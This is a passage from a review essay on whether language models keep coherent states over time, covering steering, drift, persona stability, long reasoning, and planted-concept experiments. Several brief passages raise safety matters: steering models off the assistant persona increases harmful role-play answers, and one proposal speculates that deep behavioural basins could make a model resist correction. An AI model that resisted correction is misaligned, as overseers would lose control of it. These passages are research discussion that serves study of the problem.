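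In one case, steering pushed Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions while it explained probability. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation. It restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% it restarted and improved. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time, and no model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. The count excludes any recovery that a model didn't mention in its response.

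Switching off 26 dictionary features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers cut restarts by a quarter. Switching off random features with similar activity did not reduce successful recoveries. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarting. This result fits both explanations, because a model that reacts to its own off-topic words also needs features that respond to them.

In further controls, McKenzie and colleagues copied the openings of off-topic answers into an unsteered model. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, versus about half under steering. Off-topic words are enough to trigger a restart, and steering hinders both restarting and correcting.

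The other control measures how much ordinary on-topic words raise relevance after the restart, while the steering is still on. Across 447 episodes, steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with no helpful passage before it and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of suitable length. The text that actually followed the restarts scored 54.5. Ordinary on-topic words therefore account for 21.8 of the 45.8 points gained, or just under half.

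McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether the rest comes from an internal mechanism or from the wording of the correction. Selection may also contribute, because they count a correction as a recovery only if the answer improves. The real corrections were therefore probably chosen for their success, while the matched passages were not.

A replay would help settle this. The experimenter would give an unsteered copy of the model the exact words of an episode up to the restart, while the original kept the vectors it had cached under steering. The experimenter would then steer both equally and sample many continuations from each. Equal scores would mean that the words were enough without the cached vectors.

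### Does drift settle at an equilibrium?

In a conversation, small departures from the original task have many turns in which to build up. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured drift by comparing a model's next-token probabilities, q, with those of GPT-4.1, p, for the same conversation:

D = sum over all tokens of q × ln(q/p)

This is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. If q gives two tokens 50% each and p gives them 90% and 10%, D is 0.51.

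In one task, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user asked for an increasingly chatty style. Over eight turns, drift went up and down but did not grow steadily. In simulated conversations with a shop or an airline, reminding the models of their goal lowered average drift by 6–12%.

To look for a force that pulls drift back, Dongre and colleagues fitted the equation

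change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, drift tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below. They found a negative b every time and concluded that drift has a stable equilibrium. But pure noise also gives a negative b. If the drift at each turn is an independent draw around an average m, the expected change from the current drift D is m − D, so b is −1 even though nothing carries over between turns. In general, the share of a deviation that carries over to the next turn is 1 + b.

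| Model, rewriting task | b | Share carried over | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with reminders | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with reminders | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

The results for the larger model are almost exactly what independent noise would give. Reminders slightly raised its estimated equilibrium. In the equation fitted to the smaller model with reminders, every deviation changes sign and grows by 44% per turn, so the equilibrium would be unstable. Eight turns give only seven changes, and in a series that short even a random walk tends to produce a negative b. The experiments show that drift stayed within bounds for eight turns, but the fits are poor evidence of a restoring force.

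A direct test would insert one badly off-task reply, keep the user's messages the same, and count the turns until drift returned to normal. In some runs, the experimenter would also have to remove the original instructions from the context, because the model could otherwise return to the task by rereading them.

### The assistant persona

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how firmly chatbots stay in the role of helpful assistant that companies train them to play. The researchers had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They subtracted the average activations for these characters from the average for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Pushing activations away from the assistant end of this axis made the models more likely to adopt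 other identities.

Lu and colleagues then tracked the models in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when the conversation was about coding or writing. All three moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the model's next response fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. An attractor would instead keep the state steady despite new input.

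The evidence is indirect because messages within a conversation tend to be similar. If every message is emotional, a lasting state and a fresh reaction to each message would produce similar activations. Sending the same final message after different conversations would separate its effect from that of the earlier messages. Shifting the activations along the axis for one turn, then comparing the results of keeping the cache and rebuilding it from the text, would show whether earlier messages affect the model through anything besides their words.

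Lu and colleagues also built a restoring force of their own. If v is the axis, with length 1, and the activations h fall below a threshold τ along it, they replace h with

h + (τ − h · v)v

With a threshold of 5 and a position of 3, this adds 2v. Applying this in several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall benchmark performance. The size of the effect suggests that the models' tendency to stay in the assistant persona is weak, and Lu and colleagues describe them as only loosely tethered to it.

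### Personality tests

Researchers also give language models personality questionnaires. For *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than 2 million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. *PERSIST*, a summary of the work, reports that written reasoning made the answers more variable, even though the models became more confident in individual tokens. Conversation history had opposite effects in large and small models. In an earlier study, *Personality at Scale* (2024), history generally made answers more variable, but it made large models steadier when they received one question at a time.

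*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that seven models answered more consistently when given conversation history. The paper attributes this to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt, in this case from its own earlier answers. Replacing those answers with forged ones would test this explanation. If a model has been answering as an introvert, but continues as an extrovert after its earlier answers are replaced with an extrovert's, then the text controls how it answers.

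Consistency between separate conversations can't come from a running internal state, because the conversations share no activations. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models playing the same patient gave very similar questionnaire scores in 50 separate runs, with a typical spread of 2–4% for five of the six models. That stability must come from the prompt and the weights. Within a single conversation, nine neutral exchanges raised the scores of four out of five models.

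How steady a model appears also depends on whether the model describes itself or observers rate how it plays a character. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models play assigned characters and compared turns 6 and 18. The models' descriptions of themselves hardly changed, but observers' ratings of strongly expressed characters fell by 2.7 to 4 points, depending on how the prompt described the character.

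### Errors during long reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering could either settle on a conclusion or wander. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the average answer, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, which is all bias. If it answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half, the average squared error is still 4, but it is all variance. If it answers 10 and 14 equally often, bias² and variance are both 4. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", which is 0, 1 and 0.5 in these cases. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version based on KL divergence.

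They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that required longer reasoning. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Longer-than-average attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones but about equally accurate.

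Extra reasoning doesn't necessarily cause inconsistency. A model may reason for longer because it is already wavering, and raising the models' reasoning budgets slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more, since it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. In the example with answers of 10 and 14, averaging four at a time would cut the variance from 4 to 1 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2.

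These results count against a single attractor that draws every attempt to the same conclusion. They don't rule out several attractors, because different attempts could settle on different answers. To check, a researcher could stop several attempts halfway and sample many endings from each. If the endings agree within each attempt but differ between attempts, each attempt's answer was already settled by the halfway point. Paraphrasing the first half would then show whether that answer depends on the exact wording.

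### Information that the text does not contain

In July 2026, Anthropic published a study of information that its Claude models hold without writing it down. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they measured how small changes to the residual stream affect the final layer at the same token and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. They then calculated

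word scores = softmax(W × normalised(Jh))

where h is an activation vector and W is the matrix that normally turns the final vector into token scores. The top words are those that h tends to make the model write at some point, even if it never does so in the text at hand.

In one test, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" ranked first in several layers. Without such instructions, the target concepts almost never appeared. But the instruction was still in the context, so the model could have retrieved it again at each token.

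The paper takes its title from a theory of the brain in which a small amount of selected information becomes available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar arrangement in a language model. When they replaced the "France" component of the model's activations with the one for "China", its answers about the country's capital, language and continent changed. Across 16 kinds of question, such swaps made the answer matching the new word the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. About 25 of these word components were typically active at once, and they never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

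Much of the model's processing doesn't depend on these representations. After "Spanish" was replaced with "French", the model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The paper takes no position on subjective experience. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses the comparison with the brain. In the brain theory, information circulates in loops, whereas in Claude it spreads through later layers and, by attention, to later tokens.

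Some of the information lasted for many tokens. When the model read lists that covered four categories in turn, words from the current category stayed active throughout its 20 entries and faded within a few words of the next category starting. Gurnee and colleagues infer that a new category, rather than the passage of tokens, clears the old one. But each new animal in a list of animals also renews the category. A stretch of neutral text after the last animal would show how long the category lasts without being renewed.

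Another experiment produced something like two basins of attraction, though across layers. The researchers replaced the input vector for a country's name with a blend of the vectors for two countries, and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activations changed in proportion to the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to those for one country, then switched abruptly to those for the other as the blend changed. The single neuron with feedback sorts its inputs like this, but so does any steep threshold. Nudging the activations in a later layer partway towards the other country would show which explanation is right, since only an attractor would bring them back.

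The best evidence that a model's internal state can persist independently of the text comes from experiments that plant a concept in its activations. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that its activations might contain an implanted thought, and added the direction for a word such as "lightning" at every token of the user's message. They stopped adding it before the model's reply, which they began with a claim to have detected something. When the model reached the point in the reply where the concept belonged, it named the planted one in just over half of the trials. Earlier words can't explain this, because they were the same with or without the planted concept.

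The result meets two conditions for sustained organisation, persistence and dependence on history, but the experiment didn't test recovery. The result also depends on attention: disabling the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that best relay these directions cut the reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce them. The concept therefore seems to stay in the cache until the model uses it in the reply, as the planned rhyme did. Rebuilding the cache from the same text would erase the concept.

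## Do logic and probability fail in principle to capture coherence over time?

A language model can keep up a formal tone for pages, and experiments have not yet shown whether an attractor helps maintain it. Some researchers think part of the problem is that the usual mathematical formalisms leave out something essential about how a system stays coherent as it changes.

The objection could mean that logic and probability cannot express coherence over time, cannot predict it, or cannot explain it. The first claim is wrong, because a probabilistic model with two states can express such coherence. The claim that they cannot explain it is harder to dismiss.

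### Qualities with fixed names

*Towards a generalized theory comprising digital, neuromorphic and unconventional computing* (Jaeger, 2021) compares logic, probability and dynamical systems as foundations for a theory of computing. Jaeger distinguishes descriptions of how a machine works from descriptions of what it is doing in terms that a person would recognise as thinking. In logic, a program describes how the machine works, and logical formulas describe what it is doing. In dynamical systems, differential equations describe the mechanism, while attractors and similar shapes represent concepts or memories.

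Time plays no role in logical inference. If all wrens are birds and all birds have feathers, then wrens have feathers, no matter when anyone draws the conclusion. Jaeger cites Turing's remark that a person doing a calculation could walk away, forget about it and resume later. The person can resume because the written symbols stay the same, so digital hardware needs memory that keeps symbols unchanged.

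Representing a probability can itself take time. Some machines represent a distribution by drawing random samples from it, so they don't represent it exactly at any single instant, but the representation becomes more accurate as samples accumulate. For an event with a probability of 50%, the typical error is 5 percentage points after 100 samples and 0.5 after 10,000.

Jaeger nevertheless finds the same assumption in both formalisms. A logician writes Male(Peter), and a statistician defines a variable, gender, whose value for Peter is "male". Each introduces a symbol for a quality and assumes that the quality stays the same throughout the process, even though its value can change. Jaeger thinks this assumption prevents a general theory of computing.

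In an example from Jaeger's closing section, someone with small lights attached to their joints moves around a dark room, and an observer who sees only the lights can tell walking from running or waltzing. The observer later reports the movement in separate words, but during the movement the observer's state of mind changes continuously along with the lights. Jaeger wants a mathematics of "gradual qualitative change", in which qualities themselves change. He imagines it as a new branch between probability (for "gradual"), logic (for "qualitative") and dynamical systems (for "change").

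Jaeger does not yet see a convincing way to build it. He starts from the transistor, which has two stable conditions. In an earlier draft, he proposed generalising from these to a much wider class of "dynamical modes", but he could not yet define a mode.

Existing dynamical theory does not capture coherence over time either. Most of what mathematicians know about attractors concerns systems that receive no input, and attractors are hard even to define when input keeps arriving, as it does at every token in a language model. Jaeger also finds no general theory of how differential equations could encode, store and retrieve information over long periods. Researchers who design such memories describe each one separately, with flow diagrams and ordinary English. The standard pictures of attractors also leave out speed. Two networks can have the same picture even if one takes 10 steps to leave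 a region and the other takes 10,000.

### A neuron whose meaning drifts

Jaeger writes about brains and unconventional hardware, but training a language model is a good test of his objection. One neuron that Cammarata studied first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". A variable named "presence of iy" would describe this neuron well early in training but badly by the end.

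Probability theory can describe the change if the variables are the neuron's activations on a fixed set of texts. Suppose the texts are "Riyadh", "diy" and "do it yourself", and the activations are (1, 1, 0) early in training, (0.2, 1, 0.3) in the middle and (0, 1, 1) at the end. These numbers are invented, but any neuron has such a list. Each number is always the activation on the same text, so a random process can describe how the list changes. With enough texts, the list would distinguish any two meanings that make the neuron behave differently.

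Jaeger could reply that nothing in the list marks where one concept became another. A fixed vocabulary is enough to express the drift, and perhaps to forecast it, but a person still has to look at the numbers and recognise the new concept, "do it yourself".

Jaeger concedes that logic and set theory can express all of mathematics, including differential equations, so digital computers can simulate every other formal model of computing. Every digital network is a finite-state machine, which leads to the same conclusion. Jaeger adds that the simulation may be far too slow or use far too much energy, and that it does not reproduce the model's timing in the real world. His remaining objection is that the choice of mathematics affects which processes people can recognise as computing.

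### The cost of leaving a mode

*Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models* (Kelly, 2026) makes a related argument about language models. It considers whether behavioural modes, such as apologising, refusing or writing formally, are harder to leave than to enter.

Kelly thinks the question of coherence over time never arises if a model is just a function that turns text into probabilities for the next token, because each step is a fresh use of the same function. Circuits have inputs and outputs but no modes. Everyday psychological language can describe a model as stuck in an apologetic stance, but it does not explain what would shift it. Kelly concludes that these approaches cannot represent how hard it is to move between modes. He proposes a separate "trajectory level" of explanation, which treats generation as a path through a landscape where some regions are hard to leave.

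A simple Markov chain, which is textbook probability and not Kelly's own example, shows that this conclusion is too strong. Suppose a model is in either a formal or an informal mode at each token, and leaves the formal mode with probability 0.01 and the informal one with probability 0.1. The average stay is one divided by the probability of leaving, so it is 100 tokens for the formal mode and 10 for the informal one. About 37% of formal stays last more than 100 tokens, compared with 0.003% of informal ones. Over a long text, 91% of tokens are in the formal mode.

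The chain can also represent how strongly a model must be steered to change modes. The odds of leaving are 1 to 99 in the formal mode and 1 to 9 in the informal mode. Suppose that steering adds its strength to the logarithm of these odds. Steering then needs a strength of ln 99 = 4.60 in the formal mode and ln 9 = 2.20 in the informal mode to make leaving as likely as staying. The formal mode is therefore about 2.1 times as hard to leave as to enter.

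A next-token model could behave this way. If the latest word always shows which mode the text is in, a fixed function from text to probabilities is enough to produce both the long stays and the asymmetry.

Two states are not always enough. In this chain, the probability of leaving the formal mode is 0.01 no matter how long the text has been in that mode. A repeating loop of text can become harder to break the longer it continues, so a chain that describes it needs more states to record the loop's length. The larger chain is still a probability model.

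### What the asymmetry coefficient would measure

Kelly's proposed experiment could be useful even if the philosophical argument fails. The experimenter trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and scores how far the model is in a given mode. They then look for the shortest steering vector that moves the score across a fixed threshold within a set number of tokens. If R_in is the length needed to enter the mode and R_out the length needed to leave it, the asymmetry coefficient is

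A = R_out / R_in

If entering takes a vector of length 3 and leaving takes one of length 6, A is 2. Kelly derives different predictions from four explanations of why modes persist.

| Why the mode persists | Predicted A | How the mode ends under steering | Does the route into the mode matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows its context | About 1 | Smoothly | No |
| Training reinforced entry more than exit | Above 1, but only for modes such as refusal that safety training reinforced | Smoothly, with more resistance | No |
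| Generated text reinforces itself | Above 1 | Gradually | No |
| The mode is a basin in a landscape | Above 1, including for neutral modes such as wordiness | It resists small pushes, then ends abruptly | Yes |

Kelly reports no results but specifies which outcomes would count against the trajectory account. Suppressing the direction in activation space that controls refusal could provide further evidence. If refusal is a basin, the asymmetry should remain. This matters for safety because a model with deep basins for harmful behaviour might be hard to correct even with a strong control signal.

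The predictions do not follow as neatly as they appear to in the table. Kelly writes A as a function of the steering strength γ, but defines each resistance as the smallest strength that works, so A does not depend on γ. The prediction for attractors also has a problem.

The single neuron with feedback has two attractors, but A is exactly 1 because the neuron switches up at an input of 0.533 and down at −0.533. A constant extra input of 0.2 shifts these thresholds to 0.333 and −0.733. A is then 2.2 for the upper state and 0.45 for the lower one. These values are reciprocals because leaving one state means entering the other.

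The same applies to any pair of opposite modes. If a text must be either formal or informal, and the threshold is the same in both directions, A for one mode is the reciprocal of A for the other, so they cannot both be above 1, however deep their basins are. The neuron also enters each state as abruptly as it leaves, whereas Kelly expects smooth entry. Smooth entry would make sense only if the model started somewhere without a basin of its own.

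Nor does an abrupt exit prove that there is an attractor. Consider a unit with no memory, whose output for an input u is

1 / (1 + exp(−5(3 + u)))

As u falls from −2 to −4, the memoryless unit's output drops from 0.993 to 0.007. The unit differs from the neuron when the push is removed, because it switches back as soon as u rises past −3, whereas the neuron without the extra input stays in its lower state until u exceeds 0.533. Steering a language model out of a mode and then gradually removing the steering would therefore be a better test than looking only at the shape of the exit, if the experimenter controls for the text written in the meantime.

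### When the text is identical

Kelly regards path dependence as the strongest evidence for trajectory dynamics. In such a case, two copies of a model would reach the same apparent state by different routes, and one would then be harder to move out of that state than the other. The strength of this evidence would depend on what counts as the same state.

Suppose a model writes a 500-token letter, and someone pastes that letter into a fresh copy of the model with the same opening prompt. If nobody has steered either copy, the tokens and weights determine every internal vector. The two copies are therefore in the same state, apart from small rounding differences, and the first copy's mode cannot be harder to leave than the second's.

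The routes must therefore differ in the text or in some intervention. If the earlier text differs but the probe gives both copies the same score, ordinary conditional probability can explain a difference in resistance, because the earlier text is still part of the input. For example, two histories can lead to belief states that give the same odds for the next token but different odds for later ones. Kelly's prediction that a model which simply follows its context will show no path dependence is right only when the whole text matches. In that case, an undisturbed transformer with deep basins would show no path dependence either.

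In a better-controlled experiment, a researcher would steer one copy of the model into a formal mode, stop steering, give the resulting text to a copy that was never steered, and measure how much steering each copy needs to leave the mode. If the amounts differed, that would be real path dependence, since the copies differ only in their cached keys and values. Experiments with planted concepts have already shown that traces of earlier steering in the cache can affect a later reply. To show that the mode is an attractor, the researcher would have to disturb it slightly and see whether the model returns to it.

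Kelly accepts that the weights and input fully determine a model's behaviour. The argument for a trajectory level is that, in practice, nobody can work out from the weights why one mode resists a push more than another.

### The Dragon Hatchling

Another approach is to build a language model whose rules are simple enough to analyse. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, developed at the company Pathway, which stores its working memory in the connections between neurons. Some connections are fixed after training, while others, written σ(i, j), change as the model processes text.

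The design combines a rule from logic with one from neuroscience. The logical rule is modus ponens: if i is true and i implies j, then j is true. In the model's graded version, a belief of strength X(i) adds

X(i) × σ(i, j)

to the evidence for j. The other rule is Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when activity in one neuron precedes activity in another. If Y(i) is the earlier activity and X(j) the later one, σ(i, j) grows by

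Y(i) × X(j)

For example, a belief of 0.8 and a connection of 0.5 contribute 0.4 to the evidence for j. If Y(i) is 0.6 and X(j) is 0.5, the connection then grows by 0.3, to 0.8, before any fading.

The model repeats four rounds in every layer, and usually has eight layers:

1. Active neurons send signals through the changing connections, which reads the memory. The connections then fade slightly.
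2. Pairs of neurons that were active in succession strengthen their connections, which writes to the memory.
3. Fixed connections turn what the model has just read into new activity, but only in neurons that the current context has already made active.
4. Other fixed connections pass this activity on to the next layer.

In this design, the same update is both a weighted inference and a step of a dynamical system, which makes it harder to treat logic and dynamics as rivals. Kosowski and colleagues describe σ(i, j) as the strength of the model's bias toward considering the step from i to j next, and caution that it is not a truth value. They leave open how far these rules amount to programming in logic.

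A separate number for every pair of neurons would require a great many parameters, so the trained version instead gives each neuron three learned vectors, typically of 256 numbers each. With vectors of that size, a model with a billion parameters would have about 1.3 million neurons. Each neuron broadcasts a message, and all neurons receive the same sum of these messages. At sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, the model did about as well as transformers with the GPT-2 design on language and translation tasks. Only about 5% of the Y activations were above zero at a time, and some individual connections strengthened whenever a particular concept came up.

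In one version of the model, the equations also imply that this memory gradually loses the difference between two pasts if the same tokens follow both. At each token, a layer adds a new term to its memory and then shrinks the total by a fixed factor. The new term depends on the current token and the layers below, but not on the layer's own memory. Suppose two copies of the model with different pasts read the same tokens from now on. The lowest layer adds identical terms in both copies, so the difference between its two memories only shrinks. With a factor of 0.99, about 0.004% of the difference is left after 1,000 tokens. The second layer then receives almost identical signals in both copies, so its difference fades too, and the same happens in each layer above.

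Under identical input, this version therefore loses the effect of its past state, as a simple state-space layer does, and it has no separate attractors that could keep the two copies apart. Another version rotates the stored values instead of shrinking them, which preserves the difference between the copies but does not correct errors. In either version, a self-sustaining state would have to involve the text the model generates and then receives as input.

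### From local rules to long-run laws

Kosowski and colleagues point out that tests give little assurance when a model works on a task longer than any in the tests, or when two separately tested models begin to exchange messages. They designed their model with the larger aim of proving that, as the number of neurons grows, the behaviour of such models approaches a limit that does not depend on the details of any one model. Short tests of small models could then support predictions about large models running for a long time. They call this goal "axiomatic AI".

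Pathway's *The Equations of Reasoning* (2026) compares the project to David Hilbert's 1900 problem of deriving the laws of continuous matter from the motion of atoms. Pathway hopes that laws of this kind will let developers predict when errors grow or old memories take over, and use models only where these effects stay within bounds.

So far, the proofs mostly concern what the model can express. They show that the local rules can reproduce all of the trained version's operations except vector normalisation. Kosowski and colleagues discuss the large-scale limit only as something that would be useful if it exists.

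Local rules alone may not determine long-run behaviour. Suppose that a connection keeps 99% of its strength at each token, and that the model's own output then strengthens it. If the output adds 0.5%, the strength halves about every 138 tokens. If it adds 2%, the strength doubles about every 70 tokens until something else limits it. The rule is the same in both cases, but whether the connection fades or grows out of control depends on a number set by training. A law for a whole family of models would have to predict such numbers, or show that they average out.

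### Expressing is not explaining

Critics of probability can fairly reply that the two probabilities in the two-state chain come from outside the model. These probabilities determine the average stay in each mode but don't explain why one is ten times as long as the other.

The neuron with feedback shows what a better explanation could add. Suppose random noise occasionally knocks it from one state to the other. A two-state chain fitted to a long recording could predict quite well how long it stays in each state on average. But if someone raises the feedback weight from 2 to 3, the chain can't predict the effect and has to be fitted again. The neuron's equation predicts that the input needed to switch it rises from 0.533 to 1.30, so it will be much harder to knock out of either state.

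This is a real advantage, but it belongs to a model that combines dynamics with probability, since the noise causes the switching. Probability can also explain structure without attractors. The theory of belief states correctly predicted how many dimensions a small transformer would use, based on what an optimal predictor must remember. Similarly, the two-state automaton for parity explains why a network can ignore almost everything about the bits it has read. Each formalism explains some networks well, which counts against the idea that logic or probability fails in principle.

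Kelly defends the trajectory level by appealing to weak emergence, the philosophical idea that a high-level pattern deserves its own description if nobody can practically derive it from the lower level. But this standard would also justify a two-state chain if it summarised a model's behaviour well. Researchers would need evidence that real models have basins and barriers to favour that description over the chain.

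### Is a theory out of reach?

Simon and colleagues answer five common arguments against a mathematical theory of deep learning. None is about coherence over time, but some of the replies apply to it.

Simon and colleagues dispute the argument that a theory would exist by now if it were possible, given that capable people have tried for decades. They reply that highly successful networks are recent, that experiments now give quick feedback, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. The same reply applies to Jaeger's point about systems with continuous input, because the early state of a theory is not evidence that a mature one is impossible.

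Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are too simple to help explain language models. Simon and colleagues agree that extending the theory to language models will take a long time, but they expect theories of individual parts to be useful sooner. They mention methods based on the neural tangent kernel that trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples.

Simon and colleagues reply to people who care only about high-level behaviour that deep learning needs a psychology as well as a physics and a biology, each studying the same system at a different level. Kelly's modes would fit naturally into the psychology. Others say the field needs a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues think it needs both.

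The last argument is that AI will understand itself before people do. One reply is that human experts will remain involved in the decisive work, but this is a forecast and could prove wrong. The other replies, which do not depend on this forecast, are that theory is already useful and that a theory people can follow would help with human oversight of AI systems.

Simon and colleagues also think some version of the information-theoretic account, in which learning compresses data, will probably prove right, but they do not think it is enough because it does not yet specify how the architecture and training carry out the compression.
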